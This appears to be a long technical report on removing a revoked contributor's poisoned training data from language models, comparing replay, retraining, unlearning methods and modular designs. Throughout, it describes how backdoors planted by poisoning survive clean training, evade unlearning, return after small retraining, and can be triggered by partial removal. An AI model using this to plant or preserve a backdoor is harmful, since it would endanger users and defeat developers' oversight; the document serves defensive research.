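During replay, the software replaces each removed document with a blank example that has no weight, and keeps all the other documents in their original positions. Abdullah X compared the result with a separate run from the same checkpoint that also gave the removed documents no weight. The two matched bit for bit in every test, on models with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. In the largest model, all 2,775,208,960 stored values and the optimizer state were identical.

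In the smallest model, Abdullah X also tried removing the documents and closing the gaps. The resulting parameters were different every time because the remaining documents fell into different batches, but that model is equally free of the removed documents. "The model without X" can therefore mean several different models, and a developer who promises exact removal has to specify which one.

The experiments also confirmed that replay saves little when the removed documents are scattered. Replay for the smallest model repeated only 41% of the training steps when the removed documents all came from late in the run, but had to start from the beginning when they were a random 5% of the data. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, removing a random 5% took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. Abdullah X warns that large, scattered removals will generally force nearly full replay.

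All the runs used a single chip and continued training existing models, so nobody has shown that this works for a full pretraining run on thousands of chips. Splitting the work between chips makes it harder to repeat every calculation in the same order. Abdullah X also tested only one removal per run, but a trust scheme would need many.

A developer who only wants to remove X's influence doesn't need a bit-for-bit match, because an ordinary rerun without X's documents also produces a model that never learned from them. An exact match is more useful for an audit, because an inspector with the same records and equipment could repeat the replay and check that the developer had left X out. The inspector would still have to trust that the records were genuine.

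### Putting less trusted sources last

Replay would take less time if the documents most likely to be revoked came near the end of training. If Ai2 had kept all its less trusted sources for the last tenth of the main pretraining stage, it could revoke one of them by repeating about 16 days of work instead of 56. Those 16 days consist of about 4.5 days of that stage, 2.5 days of later work on the base model and 9 days of post-training.

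The risk is that poison may have more influence when a model is trained on it late. Souly and colleagues found that one backdoor slowly weakened as training continued on clean text, and less clean text follows poison that comes late. Ai2 saves its best material for late in training. *Olmo 3* describes training on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding. This suggests that Ai2 expects late data to have a large effect for its size, although this data was also better than the general text.

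Late poison is probably somewhat more dangerous than early poison, but no experiment has measured this in a full-sized training run, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Olmo 3's learning rate had fallen to about a tenth of its peak by the end of the main pretraining stage, so each late document changed the model less than an earlier one would have. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment barely weakened during clean post-training, so a longer period of clean training might not have helped much.

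A reasonable compromise would be to put the less trusted sources late in the main stage and finish with carefully checked data, as Ai2 already does. This would keep most of the saving and still give the model some clean training afterwards. But the developer would have to guess which sources it might later revoke. Someone like Jia Tan would have been among the trusted contributors at the start of the run, and removing their work would require almost a full replay.

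Training separate parts of a model on separate shards of the data is another way to limit how much has to be repeated.

### Removing several contributors at once

If removing one contributor's data means repeating nearly the whole training run, removing data from 50 at the same time takes almost no extra compute. A developer can therefore keep a list of revoked contributors and remove all their data in the next rerun.

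Suppose a developer revokes one contributor a month, and each rerun costs $2.75 million, the figure for Olmo 3. Rerunning after each revocation would cost $33 million a year. Quarterly reruns would cost $11 million a year, and an annual rerun would cost $2.75 million. But each revoked contributor's influence would remain for longer, since the average wait before a rerun starts would be about six weeks with quarterly reruns and six months with annual ones.

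A fixed schedule is too slow for a dangerous backdoor, so the developer should start a rerun early if one case is serious enough, and remove everyone else on the list at the same time.

### Waiting for the next model

The cheapest option is to keep using the present model and leave X out of the next one. This adds almost nothing to the next model's cost, and the wait may be short because the industry moves quickly. A retrained model could also be out of date by the time it is ready. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would get a better result.

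However, some new models are made by continuing to train an earlier one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an update to an open Swiss model that was made this way. The update used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours of electricity, compared with roughly 5 for pretraining the original. Olmo 3.1 was made by training the Olmo 3 reasoning model for 21 more days with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, were built on GPT-4o and its smaller version.

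Leaving X's documents out of an update like this would not remove what the model had already learned from them. Further training can't be relied on to erase it, since the agent backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training. A developer who decides to wait must therefore wait for the next model trained from scratch, which may be several releases away, and should record which earlier model each new one is built on.

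### When is retraining worth the cost?

Retraining doesn't prevent all the harm that would occur before the next clean model, because the old model may stay in service while the new one is in training. The developer should count only the months in between. Retraining is worth the cost if

h × (T − R) > C.

- C is the full cost of retraining now, including post-training, testing and the delay to other projects.
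- T is the number of months until the next model trained from scratch replaces the present one.
- R is the number of months that retraining and release would take.
- h is the expected harm per month from keeping the present model in service. It should include harm to users and the public, even if the developer would not have to pay for it. If several revoked contributors are waiting for removal, h is the total for all of them.

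If R is as long as T, retraining is pointless however serious the harm.

Suppose a developer has a model like Grok 4, so C is at least $490 million. The next model from scratch is due in 11 months, and retraining would take 5. Retraining would avoid 6 months of harm, so it is worthwhile if the expected harm is more than about $82 million a month. If an attack through the backdoor would cause $2 billion of damage, retraining breaks even when the chance of an attack is about 4.1% a month.

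For a model like Olmo 3, with C at $2.75 million, T at 8 months and R at 2, the break-even point is about $460,000 a month. If an attack would cause $20 million of damage, that corresponds to a 2.3% chance of an attack each month. All these numbers except the two training costs are invented, and a real developer would struggle to estimate the chance of an attack. The rule is most useful when rough numbers are enough to give a clear answer.

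A temporary defence can make retraining harder to justify. If the developer knows the trigger, it can block requests that contain it. If the block prevents 90% of the expected harm, retraining in the Grok 4 example is justified only when the chance of an attack without the block is above 41% a month. The block doesn't protect against other triggers that X may have planted, so the developer should be cautious about assuming such a large reduction.

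The developer could also immediately replace the model with an older one that wasn't trained on X's documents. This would stop the harm from the backdoor, but customers may leave if the older model is worse. Retraining is then worthwhile if it would save more income than it costs. If the developer would lose $100 million a month, retraining would save $600 million over the 6 months, more than its $490 million cost.

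## Can unlearning remove a revoked contributor's influence?

A developer that is waiting for a retrained model, or can't afford one, can try approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing model without fully retraining it. This can take minutes instead of months. Some methods have removed simple backdoors from image classifiers, but the evidence for language models is much weaker, so for now unlearning is at best a stopgap.

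### Three ways to adjust a finished model

Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training data. Gradient ascent does the reverse for unwanted documents, changing the parameters in whatever direction raises the loss on them. Researchers often combine it with ordinary training on the other documents, so that the method tries to make this total as small as possible:

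λ₁ × (average loss on kept documents) − λ₂ × (average loss on removed documents)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between preserving and forgetting. But the loss on the removed documents can rise without limit, and the model may become useless as it does. Georgiev, Park and colleagues explain that a perfect method would raise the loss on each document only to its level in a retrained model. The developer doesn't know that level without retraining, and different documents reach it at different times, so no single stopping point is right for all of them.

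Preference-style methods slow the damage. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe one called negative preference optimisation, which trains the model to rank the unwanted responses lower. In effect, it is gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

w = 2 / (1 + (p₀/p)^β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the unwanted text, p is the probability it gives now, and β sets how quickly the weight w changes. At the start, p equals p₀ and w is 1. If β is 1 and the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, w is only 0.18, so that example contributes little to further updates. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that this method balanced forgetting and general ability better than plain gradient ascent in tests on facts about fictional authors.

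Selective synaptic dampening requires no further training. It estimates how strongly each parameter affects the loss on the unwanted data and on the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters with an unusually high ratio of the first effect to the second. This should work best when the unwanted behaviour depends on a few parameters.

### When the developer has found only some of the poison

Most work on unlearning began with privacy. When a person asks a company to delete their data, the company knows which records to remove, and retraining without them solves the problem completely. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) argued that poisoned data needs separate treatment because a developer will rarely find all of it. The rest stays in the data the developer believes is clean, and retraining on that data can plant a backdoor again.

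Removing good but private data usually makes a model slightly worse, while removing poison should make it better. The developer can also keep the poisoned documents to study them, since nobody has asked for them to be deleted.

Goel and colleagues tested five methods on image classifiers, mainly with two collections of 50,000 training images each. They manipulated the images in two ways:

- For the backdoor test, they turned about three pixels white in the corner of 500 images, or 1% of the collection, and gave all of these images the same label. The classifier learned to give that label to any image with the white pixels.
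- For the confusion test, they swapped the labels on half the images in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. This changed 10% of the images in the collection with 10 classes and 1% in the one with 100 classes.

They then flagged a random share of the manipulated images, from 10% to 100%, for each method and measured how well the repaired model classified new images of the affected kind.

Retraining failed the backdoor test even when the researchers had identified 80% of the poisoned images. The remaining 100 poisoned images, 0.2% of the training data, kept the backdoor working. Retraining did better in the confusion test, where the model improved steadily as they identified more of the wrong labels.

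Selective synaptic dampening removed the backdoor even when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified. It took 1.8 minutes, compared with about 50 for retraining. But on the 10-class dataset, it cut accuracy on ordinary images from 90.5% to about 81.6%, a loss few developers would accept in a commercial model. It also failed the confusion test completely.

Goel and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. For the backdoor, a few parameters were up to about 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to the rest. For the swapped labels, the highest ratio was below 200 and the effect was spread over many parameters, so the method had no small group of parameters to shrink. A language model's response to an odd string of symbols might resemble the white-pixel backdoor, while a planted preference for one company might be more like the swapped cat and dog labels, but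 nobody appears to have tested this.

A newer method, from *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of the damage. It takes one step of gradient ascent, resets the parameters most closely connected to the removed data, and then trains the model on the remaining data. With 100 poisoned images in the 10-class collection, the method restored high accuracy on the affected images even when the researchers had identified only 10 of them. In the 100-class collection, a slower method did better.

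Newatia and colleagues also tried their method on language models, where they removed facts about fictional authors instead of poison. It worked when they removed 1% of the authors. When they removed 5% or 10%, the model forgot the authors but also lost general ability.

### When the developer has found all of it

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) made the task much easier for eight unlearning methods by giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing power used in the original training. For a model like Grok 4, that 10% would cost about $49 million.

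The researchers poisoned an image classifier and a GPT-2 model trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. In the backdoor test on GPT-2, they changed 1.5% of the training reviews so that a trigger word, such as "Disney", would make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. None of the methods they tried removed this backdoor.

Success depended heavily on the type of attack. One attack aimed to lower the image classifier's overall accuracy, and 1,250 poisoned images cut it to 69.6%. Continued training on clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model, but typically failed against attacks with a specific target. Gradient ascent weakened targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Used against the attack on overall accuracy, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. *MUBox* (2025), another comparison of unlearning methods on image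 classifiers, also found that success varied with the type of attack and its settings.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, based on experiments with simple linear models. Poisoned examples moved the model's parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so the change is harder to undo. They also moved the parameters in a direction almost unrelated to the changes that clean training makes, so more clean training does little to reverse the change. This may also be why the agent backdoor survived clean post-training.

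Their work also casts doubt on a common way of checking unlearning, the membership inference test, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a certain example was in its training data. Most of the eight methods seemed to work by this test. The researchers then tried a more sensitive test, in which they added faint random noise to some training examples and later checked the model for traces of that exact noise. They found traces after every method. A developer who relied only on membership inference could therefore declare a poisoned model clean.

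### Language models and the return of removed behaviour

The survey by Xu and colleagues covers research up to August 2026, and most of the language-model benchmarks it lists test whether a model has forgotten facts, books or dangerous knowledge. These tests are only a rough guide to whether unlearning removes the effects of poisoned data. A developer can ask the model about a fact it should have forgotten, but may not know the trigger needed to test for a backdoor.

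One study in the survey, ToolDelete, comes closer to the case of removing an agent backdoor because it trains a model to stop a learned action, the use of selected software tools. After 20% of the model's tools were removed, its score on tasks that needed them fell from 75.7 to 28.7, while its score with the remaining tools barely changed. This selectivity is impressive, but the score on the removed tools was still well above zero.

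Partly reducing a revoked contributor's influence is not enough against an attacker who needs only one success. In the agent experiment, the largest model ran the harmful command about half the time on a single try. Suppose unlearning cut that rate to 2%. If each try were independent, an attacker with 32 tries would succeed at least once about 48% of the time (1 − 0.98³²).

The behaviour can also come back. Xu and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, which blocks an output but may leave the underlying knowledge recoverable. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the dangerous abilities of models that had undergone a leading method for removing dangerous knowledge, by training them on just 10 unrelated examples.

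Developers routinely train their models further, and many release a compressed version that needs less computing power. Either step could accidentally undo unlearning, so a developer should repeat its tests of the unlearning after every update. If a model's weights are public, an attacker can also train it further to try to undo the unlearning.

One possible protection is distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the unlearned one. A forum post, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, reports that distillation makes removal harder to undo with later training. But it can take a lot of compute, and any damage from the unlearning also affects the outputs the new model learns from.

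Cooper and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They argue that removing information from a model and preventing certain outputs are separate goals, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. A model that never learned from a document can still produce something similar by combining what it learned elsewhere. So perfectly removing X's documents would end X's influence on the model but wouldn't guarantee that the model is safe.

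### What revoking the whole contributor changes

Goel and colleagues assumed that the developer knows only about individual poisoned examples. With provenance records, a developer can also remove everything else from the same contributor. Suppose the developer has confirmed three of X's 250 poisoned documents. The benefit of revoking X depends on how many accounts X used:

| What the developer removes | Documents removed | Poisoned documents removed | Poisoned documents left |
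|---|---|---|---|
| The three confirmed documents | 3 | 3 (1.2%) | 247 |
| Everything from X's only account | 10,000 | 250 (100%) | 0 |
| Everything from 3 of X's 250 accounts | 120 | 3 (1.2%) | 247 |
| Everything from 200 of X's 250 accounts | 8,000 | 200 (80%) | 50 |

Revocation turns a very incomplete list of poisoned documents into a complete one if X submitted them all under one identity. If X spread them over Sybil identities, revoking the three known accounts is no better than deleting the three documents.

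The number of poisoned documents left probably matters more than the percentage found. Removing 80% was not enough in the image test because the remaining 100 images could still plant the backdoor. Removing 80% of X's poisoned documents would leave 50, and the gibberish attack failed with 100. But if X had planted 2,500, removing 80% would leave 500, twice as many as that attack needs. The developer rarely knows the original total, so it can't tell from the percentage alone whether it has removed enough.

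Removing everything suits retraining better than it suits approximate unlearning. Retraining without X's 9,750 harmless documents costs almost nothing extra. For gradient ascent, those documents are a serious problem, as Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) show in *Ascent Fails to Forget*. For a random set of n training examples, the chance that a model retrained without them is more or less accurate on them than on new data by at least ε is no greater than

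2e^(−2nε²).

With n = 9,750 and ε = 0.02, this chance is below 0.1%. So if X's harmless documents resemble a random sample of the corpus, a retrained model would predict them almost as well as any other text. Gradient ascent would make the model worse at predicting them, and therefore worse at predicting ordinary text too.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues confirmed the problem in image classifiers. Most of their attempts at unlearning either changed the model very little or damaged it. Some succeeded on one set of images, but removing 0.2% of the training data took about a quarter of the computation needed for retraining. They also proved that, for some simple classifiers trained on related data, gradient ascent leaves the model further from the retrained version than doing nothing would.

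Harmless documents dilute the signal for selective synaptic dampening as well. Suppose a parameter is 800 times as important to X's poison as to ordinary text, and X's other documents are ordinary. Poison is 2.5% of X's work, so the average ratio over everything X wrote is about 21 (0.025 × 800 + 0.975 × 1), which would make the parameter much harder to pick out.

The developer should therefore exclude all 10,000 of X's documents from any further training, but apply gradient ascent or dampening only to the documents it has confirmed as poison. If possible, it should find those through a random check of X's work. If X planted two backdoors and the developer has examples of only one, either method may have no effect on the other backdoor.

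Removing only part of an attacker's data can trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who adds both poison and examples that cancel its effect to the training set. The model behaves normally until the attacker requests the removal of the cancelling examples. The researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers. Revoking the whole contributor prevents the attack if both kinds of data came from one identity. But an attacker could submit them from separate accounts and arrange for the developer to catch only the account with the cancelling examples. Retraining without the removed data has the same weakness, so the developer needs to test for new bad behaviour after any removal.

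### When it is a reasonable stopgap

Unlearning makes the most sense when retraining is under way or a clean new model is due soon, and when a partial reduction in harm is still useful. Poison that lowers a model's general quality is a good candidate for unlearning, since ordinary training on clean data repaired most of that damage in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Planted opinions may be another, because clean post-training already weakens them.

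Unlearning is a poor choice as the only defence against a backdoor that lets someone take over a user's computer. The developer should stop the agent from running commands without approval, or go back to an older model, until it has a replacement model. It can still use unlearning as an extra precaution if the model keeps its other abilities.

If the developer knows the trigger, it can test the result directly. If not, it can still collect useful evidence in several ways.

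A developer can test an unlearning method by rehearsing on planted backdoors. One team secretly plants a variety of backdoors in copies of the model, using documents similar to the revoked contributor's. A second team receives some of the poisoned documents and tries to remove the backdoors. If all 30 planted backdoors disappear, the developer can be 95% confident that the method fails less than about 10% of the time on backdoors of this kind. The result is weak evidence about other kinds. The rehearsal may also be too easy, because a backdoor added to a finished model may be shallower than one learned during pretraining.

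**The developer can search X's documents for the trigger.** The model learned the trigger from X's text, so some form of it is probably there. The developer can look for phrases much more common in X's work than elsewhere, put them into thousands of requests, and compare the answers with those of a model that never learned from X. An older model may be good enough for this comparison. Such a search should find an odd string of symbols fairly easily, but it could miss an ordinary phrase or a trigger that works only in a certain situation.

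To check whether the unwanted behaviour can return, the developer can briefly train one copy of the repaired model on unrelated text, compress another, and repeat the tests on both. Xu and colleagues recommend doing the same to a comparison model that never had the behaviour. Otherwise, the developer might mistake a side effect of the extra training for the return of the backdoor.

If a repaired model gives harmless answers to 300 requests with a suspected trigger, the developer can conclude only that such requests produce the harmful response less than about 1% of the time. A widely used agent may receive millions of requests, so the developer should keep the repaired model on its list for replacement even if it passes every test.

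## Can models be built so that one source is cheap to remove?

An ordinary model stores what it learns from every source in the same parameters, which is why retraining takes so much compute and unlearning is unreliable. A developer can instead design the model so that each source affects only part of it. Researchers have tried this with separately trained models, removable modules and small groups of neurons. In experiments, these designs greatly reduce the compute needed to remove a source, but no published test has shown that any of them can remove a hidden backdoor from a large language model.

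The developer has to choose the design before training. Lizzo and Heck point out that such methods are impractical once a model is trained and in service.

### Separate models for separate shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Divide the corpus into shards, with each document in only one shard.
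2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Add each shard's data in slices, and save a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To answer a request, run all the models and take a majority vote or average their predictions.
5. To remove a document, go back to the last checkpoint before its slice and retrain only that shard's model.

Retraining only the model whose shard contained the document removes it exactly, because the other models never saw it. With 20 shards, the developer has to retrain on at most 5% of the corpus to remove one document. Dividing each shard into slices reduces retraining further, but Bourtoule and colleagues calculate that slicing alone speeds up a single removal by at most 1.5 times on average.

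The saving disappears quickly when the developer has to remove many scattered documents. If N documents are in S equal shards and the developer removes K random ones together, the expected number of documents to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

The table applies this to the example corpus of 100 million documents, with 20 shards.

| Documents to remove | Share of corpus to retrain on, if they are scattered | Share if they are all in one shard |
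|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 60 | 95% | 5% |
| 250 | Over 99.99% | 5% |

If Contributor X's 250 poisoned documents are scattered across the shards, removing them costs as much as full retraining. The developer can avoid this by putting everything from one contributor in the same shard, so that removing all 10,000 of X's documents means retraining only that shard's model. For a model like Olmo 3, this would cut the cost from $2.75 million to about $140,000, if cost is proportional to the amount of data.

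Grouping data by contributor requires a provenance record before training starts, and it works only if X used one identity. If X had 250 accounts and the developer assigned them to shards at random, X's data would be in practically every shard.

Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest grouping the data that is most likely to need removal. They simulated users in three countries with different rates of removal requests. Grouping reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. A developer could use trust scores the same way, putting new or low-scoring sources in a few small shards.

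The main drawback of sharding is lower accuracy, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA made removal 4.63 times as fast on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, removal was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points.

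In another test, Bourtoule and colleagues started from a model already trained on ImageNet and split only a second image collection into shards. With 10 shards, the score on the same measure fell by less than 1 point. A language-model developer could similarly train one base model and shard only the post-training data, but this would not help to remove poison from the pretraining data.

Sharding a whole pretraining corpus would be hard to justify. Dividing Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion tokens of general text among 20 models with 32 billion parameters each would give each model about 9 tokens per parameter, less than half the usual 20. The developer would also have to run all 20 models for every answer. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on removing data from models, also notes that more shards reduce the computation needed for each removal but leave the developer with more models to train and store.

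Bourtoule and colleagues explicitly excluded poisoning from their work, and later tests have been small. *A SISA-based Machine Unlearning Framework for Power Transformer Inter-Turn Short-Circuit Fault Localization* (2026) used data corrupted by sensor failures. With two shards, removing the bad data raised accuracy from 95.69% to 99.05%. Retraining a single model without it raised accuracy from 97.46% to 99.78%. *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) tested a deliberate attack on small control models with four shards. The attack reached only one shard, which is the easiest case for SISA.

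Exact removal also has limits that better sharding would not fix. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) also found that removing data can still activate a hidden backdoor. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA's formal guarantee assumes that nobody chooses what to remove by looking at the published model. A developer who revokes X because of the model's behaviour breaks that assumption. This probably matters more for privacy promises than for backdoors, since the retrained model is still trained without X's documents.

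### Voting limits the damage before anyone finds it

Separate models can also protect against poison that nobody has discovered. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to a shard by its hash, trains a classifier on each shard, and takes a vote. Adding one poisoned example changes only one shard, so it can change at most one vote.

In the worst case, each poisoned example takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The result is therefore safe from any number of added or deleted examples up to

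m = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down.

Here n₁ is the number of votes for the leading answer, n₂ is the number for the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 20 models classify a command as safe or dangerous for an agent to run. Fourteen vote "dangerous" and six vote "safe", and "safe" would win a tie. Then m = (14 − 6 − 1) / 2 = 3.5, which rounds down to 3. Three poisoned documents cannot have changed the verdict, whatever they contained, but four might have. The developer can calculate this from the votes without knowing whether any of the data is poisoned.

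For the guarantee to cover 250 poisoned documents, the gap must be at least 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 500 models that all agree. In the example corpus, each model would learn from only 200,000 documents.

In Levine and Feizi's experiments, voting worked much better for handwritten digits than for photographs. For the digits, they trained 1,200 models on about 50 images each. The vote was right 95.85% of the time, and for half of the test images it was right and would have stayed right even if 448 training images had been added or deleted. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a vote of 50 models was right only 70.16% of the time, and the number of changes it could withstand for half of the test images was nine. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the number of changes to five, because the individual models were much less accurate.

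Results were much better under the assumption that an attacker could change only the labels on the photographs. Every model could then learn from all the photographs and rely on its own shard only for labels. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.02%, and half of the test images were safe from 392 changed labels. This version could suit projects in which annotators label material the developer has chosen.

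Grouping by contributor makes the vote more useful against someone like X. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) assigned data to groups by user ID, so m is the number of malicious users instead of poisoned documents. All of X's documents would then affect only one vote. In a test with handwritten digits from 1,000 simulated users in 500 groups, 81% of the answers were guaranteed to be correct even if 100 users were malicious. Users cannot change their IDs after registering, but X could still register 250 IDs.

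According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a cleanly trained model. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a way to strengthen the guarantee by using each example in several models.

However, each guarantee covers only a single choice from a fixed set of answers. A language model makes a choice for every token, and changing one token can change every token after it. Voting is therefore more realistic for a small classifier that approves an agent's commands than for the large model that writes them.

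### A removable module for each data owner

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that several organisations can train without sharing their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each token. Developers usually train all the experts together on all the data, so no expert corresponds to one source.

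FlexOlmo starts with a public model that has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a second expert next to the public one in every layer. The owner then trains only the new expert and its entry in the router. Because every owner's expert is trained to work with the same public model, the developer can combine the experts without further training.

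To process a token, the router compares the token's internal representation x with a list of numbers for each expert. The better the match, the higher the expert's score. The layer's output is

y = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + p₃E₃(x) + p₄E₄(x),

where E₁ to E₄ are the four experts with the highest scores and p₁ to p₄ are weights based on those scores.

To remove an owner, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its router entry, which takes effect immediately. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news but performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks. If the developer also tuned the whole router after combining the experts, it should repeat that tuning after a removal, because the removed expert was part of the model during the original tuning.

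Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven simulated data owners, one each for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. They report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model across 31 tasks. Their published average scores rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24%, so the 41% figure probably comes from a different way of averaging. The gain was uneven. Mathematics scores rose from 8.2 to 48.5, while scores on a broad knowledge test rose from 55.9 to 60.4.

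Keeping the data separate lowered performance moderately. In a smaller comparison with four experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained jointly on all the same data scored 51.5 but used twice the computing power. With equal computing power and half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

Seven owners is a very coarse division. If X were one of many people posting on Reddit, removing the Reddit expert would also remove what it learned from everyone else's posts. The developer could instead retrain that expert without X's posts. Each expert learned from 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of the number used for the public model, so this would take much less compute than training the whole model again.

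If X's documents were in the public text, though, the developer would have to retrain the public model and then every expert built on it. The public text would include most anonymous web text.

Giving every contributor an expert is not practical. The seven owners' experts added about 30 billion parameters, or 4.3 billion each. At that size, experts for 1,000 owners would add 4.3 trillion parameters.

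Shi and colleagues tested whether outsiders could extract an owner's training text from the model, but their main experiments did not include poisoned data. If the model behaves harmfully, the design lets the developer switch off the experts one at a time and see whether the behaviour stops, which gives the result of a leave-one-out test without retraining.

A malicious owner would also have advantages. The developer never sees the owner's documents, so it cannot check a sample of them. The owner also trains its own router entry, and might be able to make the router choose the owner's expert whenever a trigger appears.

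### A few neurons for each source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a way to handle millions of sources in one model. The method divides the neurons, the small computing units inside each layer's feed-forward network, into 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others. Each source gets a selection of 100 neurons from the pool, called its mask. A random number generator picks these neurons, starting from the source's identifier, so the model can always reproduce the same mask.

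When the model trains on a document, only the shared neurons and the 100 neurons assigned to the document's source are active. Suppose only one source contains a certain fact. The shared neurons are active for every document, so training on other sources keeps disturbing what they have learned about that fact. Each neuron in the pool is active for only about one source in 80, so the source's own neurons are disturbed less often and learn the fact sooner. After that, training on the fact changes the shared neurons little.

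The model compares each request with a numerical summary of each source and activates the mask of the closest source. To remove a source, the developer blocks its mask, and the model uses the next closest source's mask instead.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and treated each article as a source. They tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions. For each question, they divided the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones. A ratio above 1 meant that the model had learned the fact.

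Switching off an article's mask sharply reduced this ratio for facts that appeared only in that article, but largely left it unchanged for facts that also appeared elsewhere. The results closely matched those of a model retrained without the articles, including for facts that the retrained model could infer from other text. By contrast, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation damaged related knowledge about as quickly as they removed the target article.

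The relearning test used a second model, also with 1 billion parameters, trained on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. Ghosal and colleagues switched off the mask for the books, trained the model on part of their text, and measured how well it predicted the rest. It relearned the books at about the same rate as a model that had never seen them. When they used negative preference optimisation to remove the books from an ordinary model, fewer than 10 training steps undid the removal.

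This is stronger evidence of removal than most unlearning methods have produced. The masks also did no obvious harm to general ability. The masked model averaged 56.0% on four standard tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

**Switching off or deleting.** Switching off a mask leaves the parameters unchanged, so anyone who has a copy of the model can switch it on again. A developer who publishes the parameters would therefore want to set the source's neurons permanently to zero. But sources share neurons, so each deletion also damages others. After the deletion of r random sources, the expected share of the pool that no longer works is

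1 − (1 − 100/8,000)^r.

| Sources deleted | Share of the pool disabled |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 55 | 50% |
| 250 | 96% |

After about 55 deletions, the remaining sources have lost half of their own neurons on average. Permanent deletion therefore suits only rare cases, while a developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch off any number of masks without this damage. A larger pool would help, but even with 80,000 neurons, the remaining sources would lose half of theirs after only about 550 deletions, and this part of the model would be almost ten times as large.

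The developer must also define the sources before training. In the Wikipedia model, each source is an article, but revocation concerns a person. The Wikipedia contributor in Xue's test had worked on 99 records. To remove that person's contributions, the developer would have to switch off all 99 articles, including everything other people had written in them. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

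They did not test the design on poison, so we can only infer its effect on a backdoor. If X submitted everything under one identity, the backdoor would probably form in X's own neurons, and switching off X's mask should disable it. Even before that, the backdoor might rarely work, because the model would have to select X's mask first.

Poison from many identities could be much harder to remove. The shared neurons store information that appears in many sources, which is desirable for ordinary facts. But if 250 accounts taught the model the same response to the same trigger, the shared neurons might store that too. The backdoor could then survive even if the developer found all 250 accounts and switched off their masks. Retraining without those accounts' data would remove it.

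Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by planting the same backdoor through 1, 10 and 250 sources, switching off all the masks involved, and comparing the results with those of retraining. They should repeat the test after post-training, because Ghosal and colleagues did not study whether post-training preserves the separation between sources.

### Later work and practical use

Most of the later work builds on FlexOlmo. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) describes how it is used by Danish Foundation Models, a project meant to let hospitals, universities and public bodies contribute to Danish-language models without sharing their data. This appears to be the closest any of the three designs has come to practical use, though the project aims to protect private data, not to remove poisoned data.

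The Danish team found that full-size experts took up too much memory as more groups joined. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaced most of these experts with much smaller add-ons. According to Ai2, the best version outperformed a model with full-size experts and had less than a third as many parameters. This makes it more realistic to include dozens of owners, though not millions.

Combining separately trained experts is also still difficult. *DistMoE* (2026) reports that FlexOlmo's training method does not produce the best routers across all subjects. One suspected reason is that the router's entry for the public expert never trains on public data.

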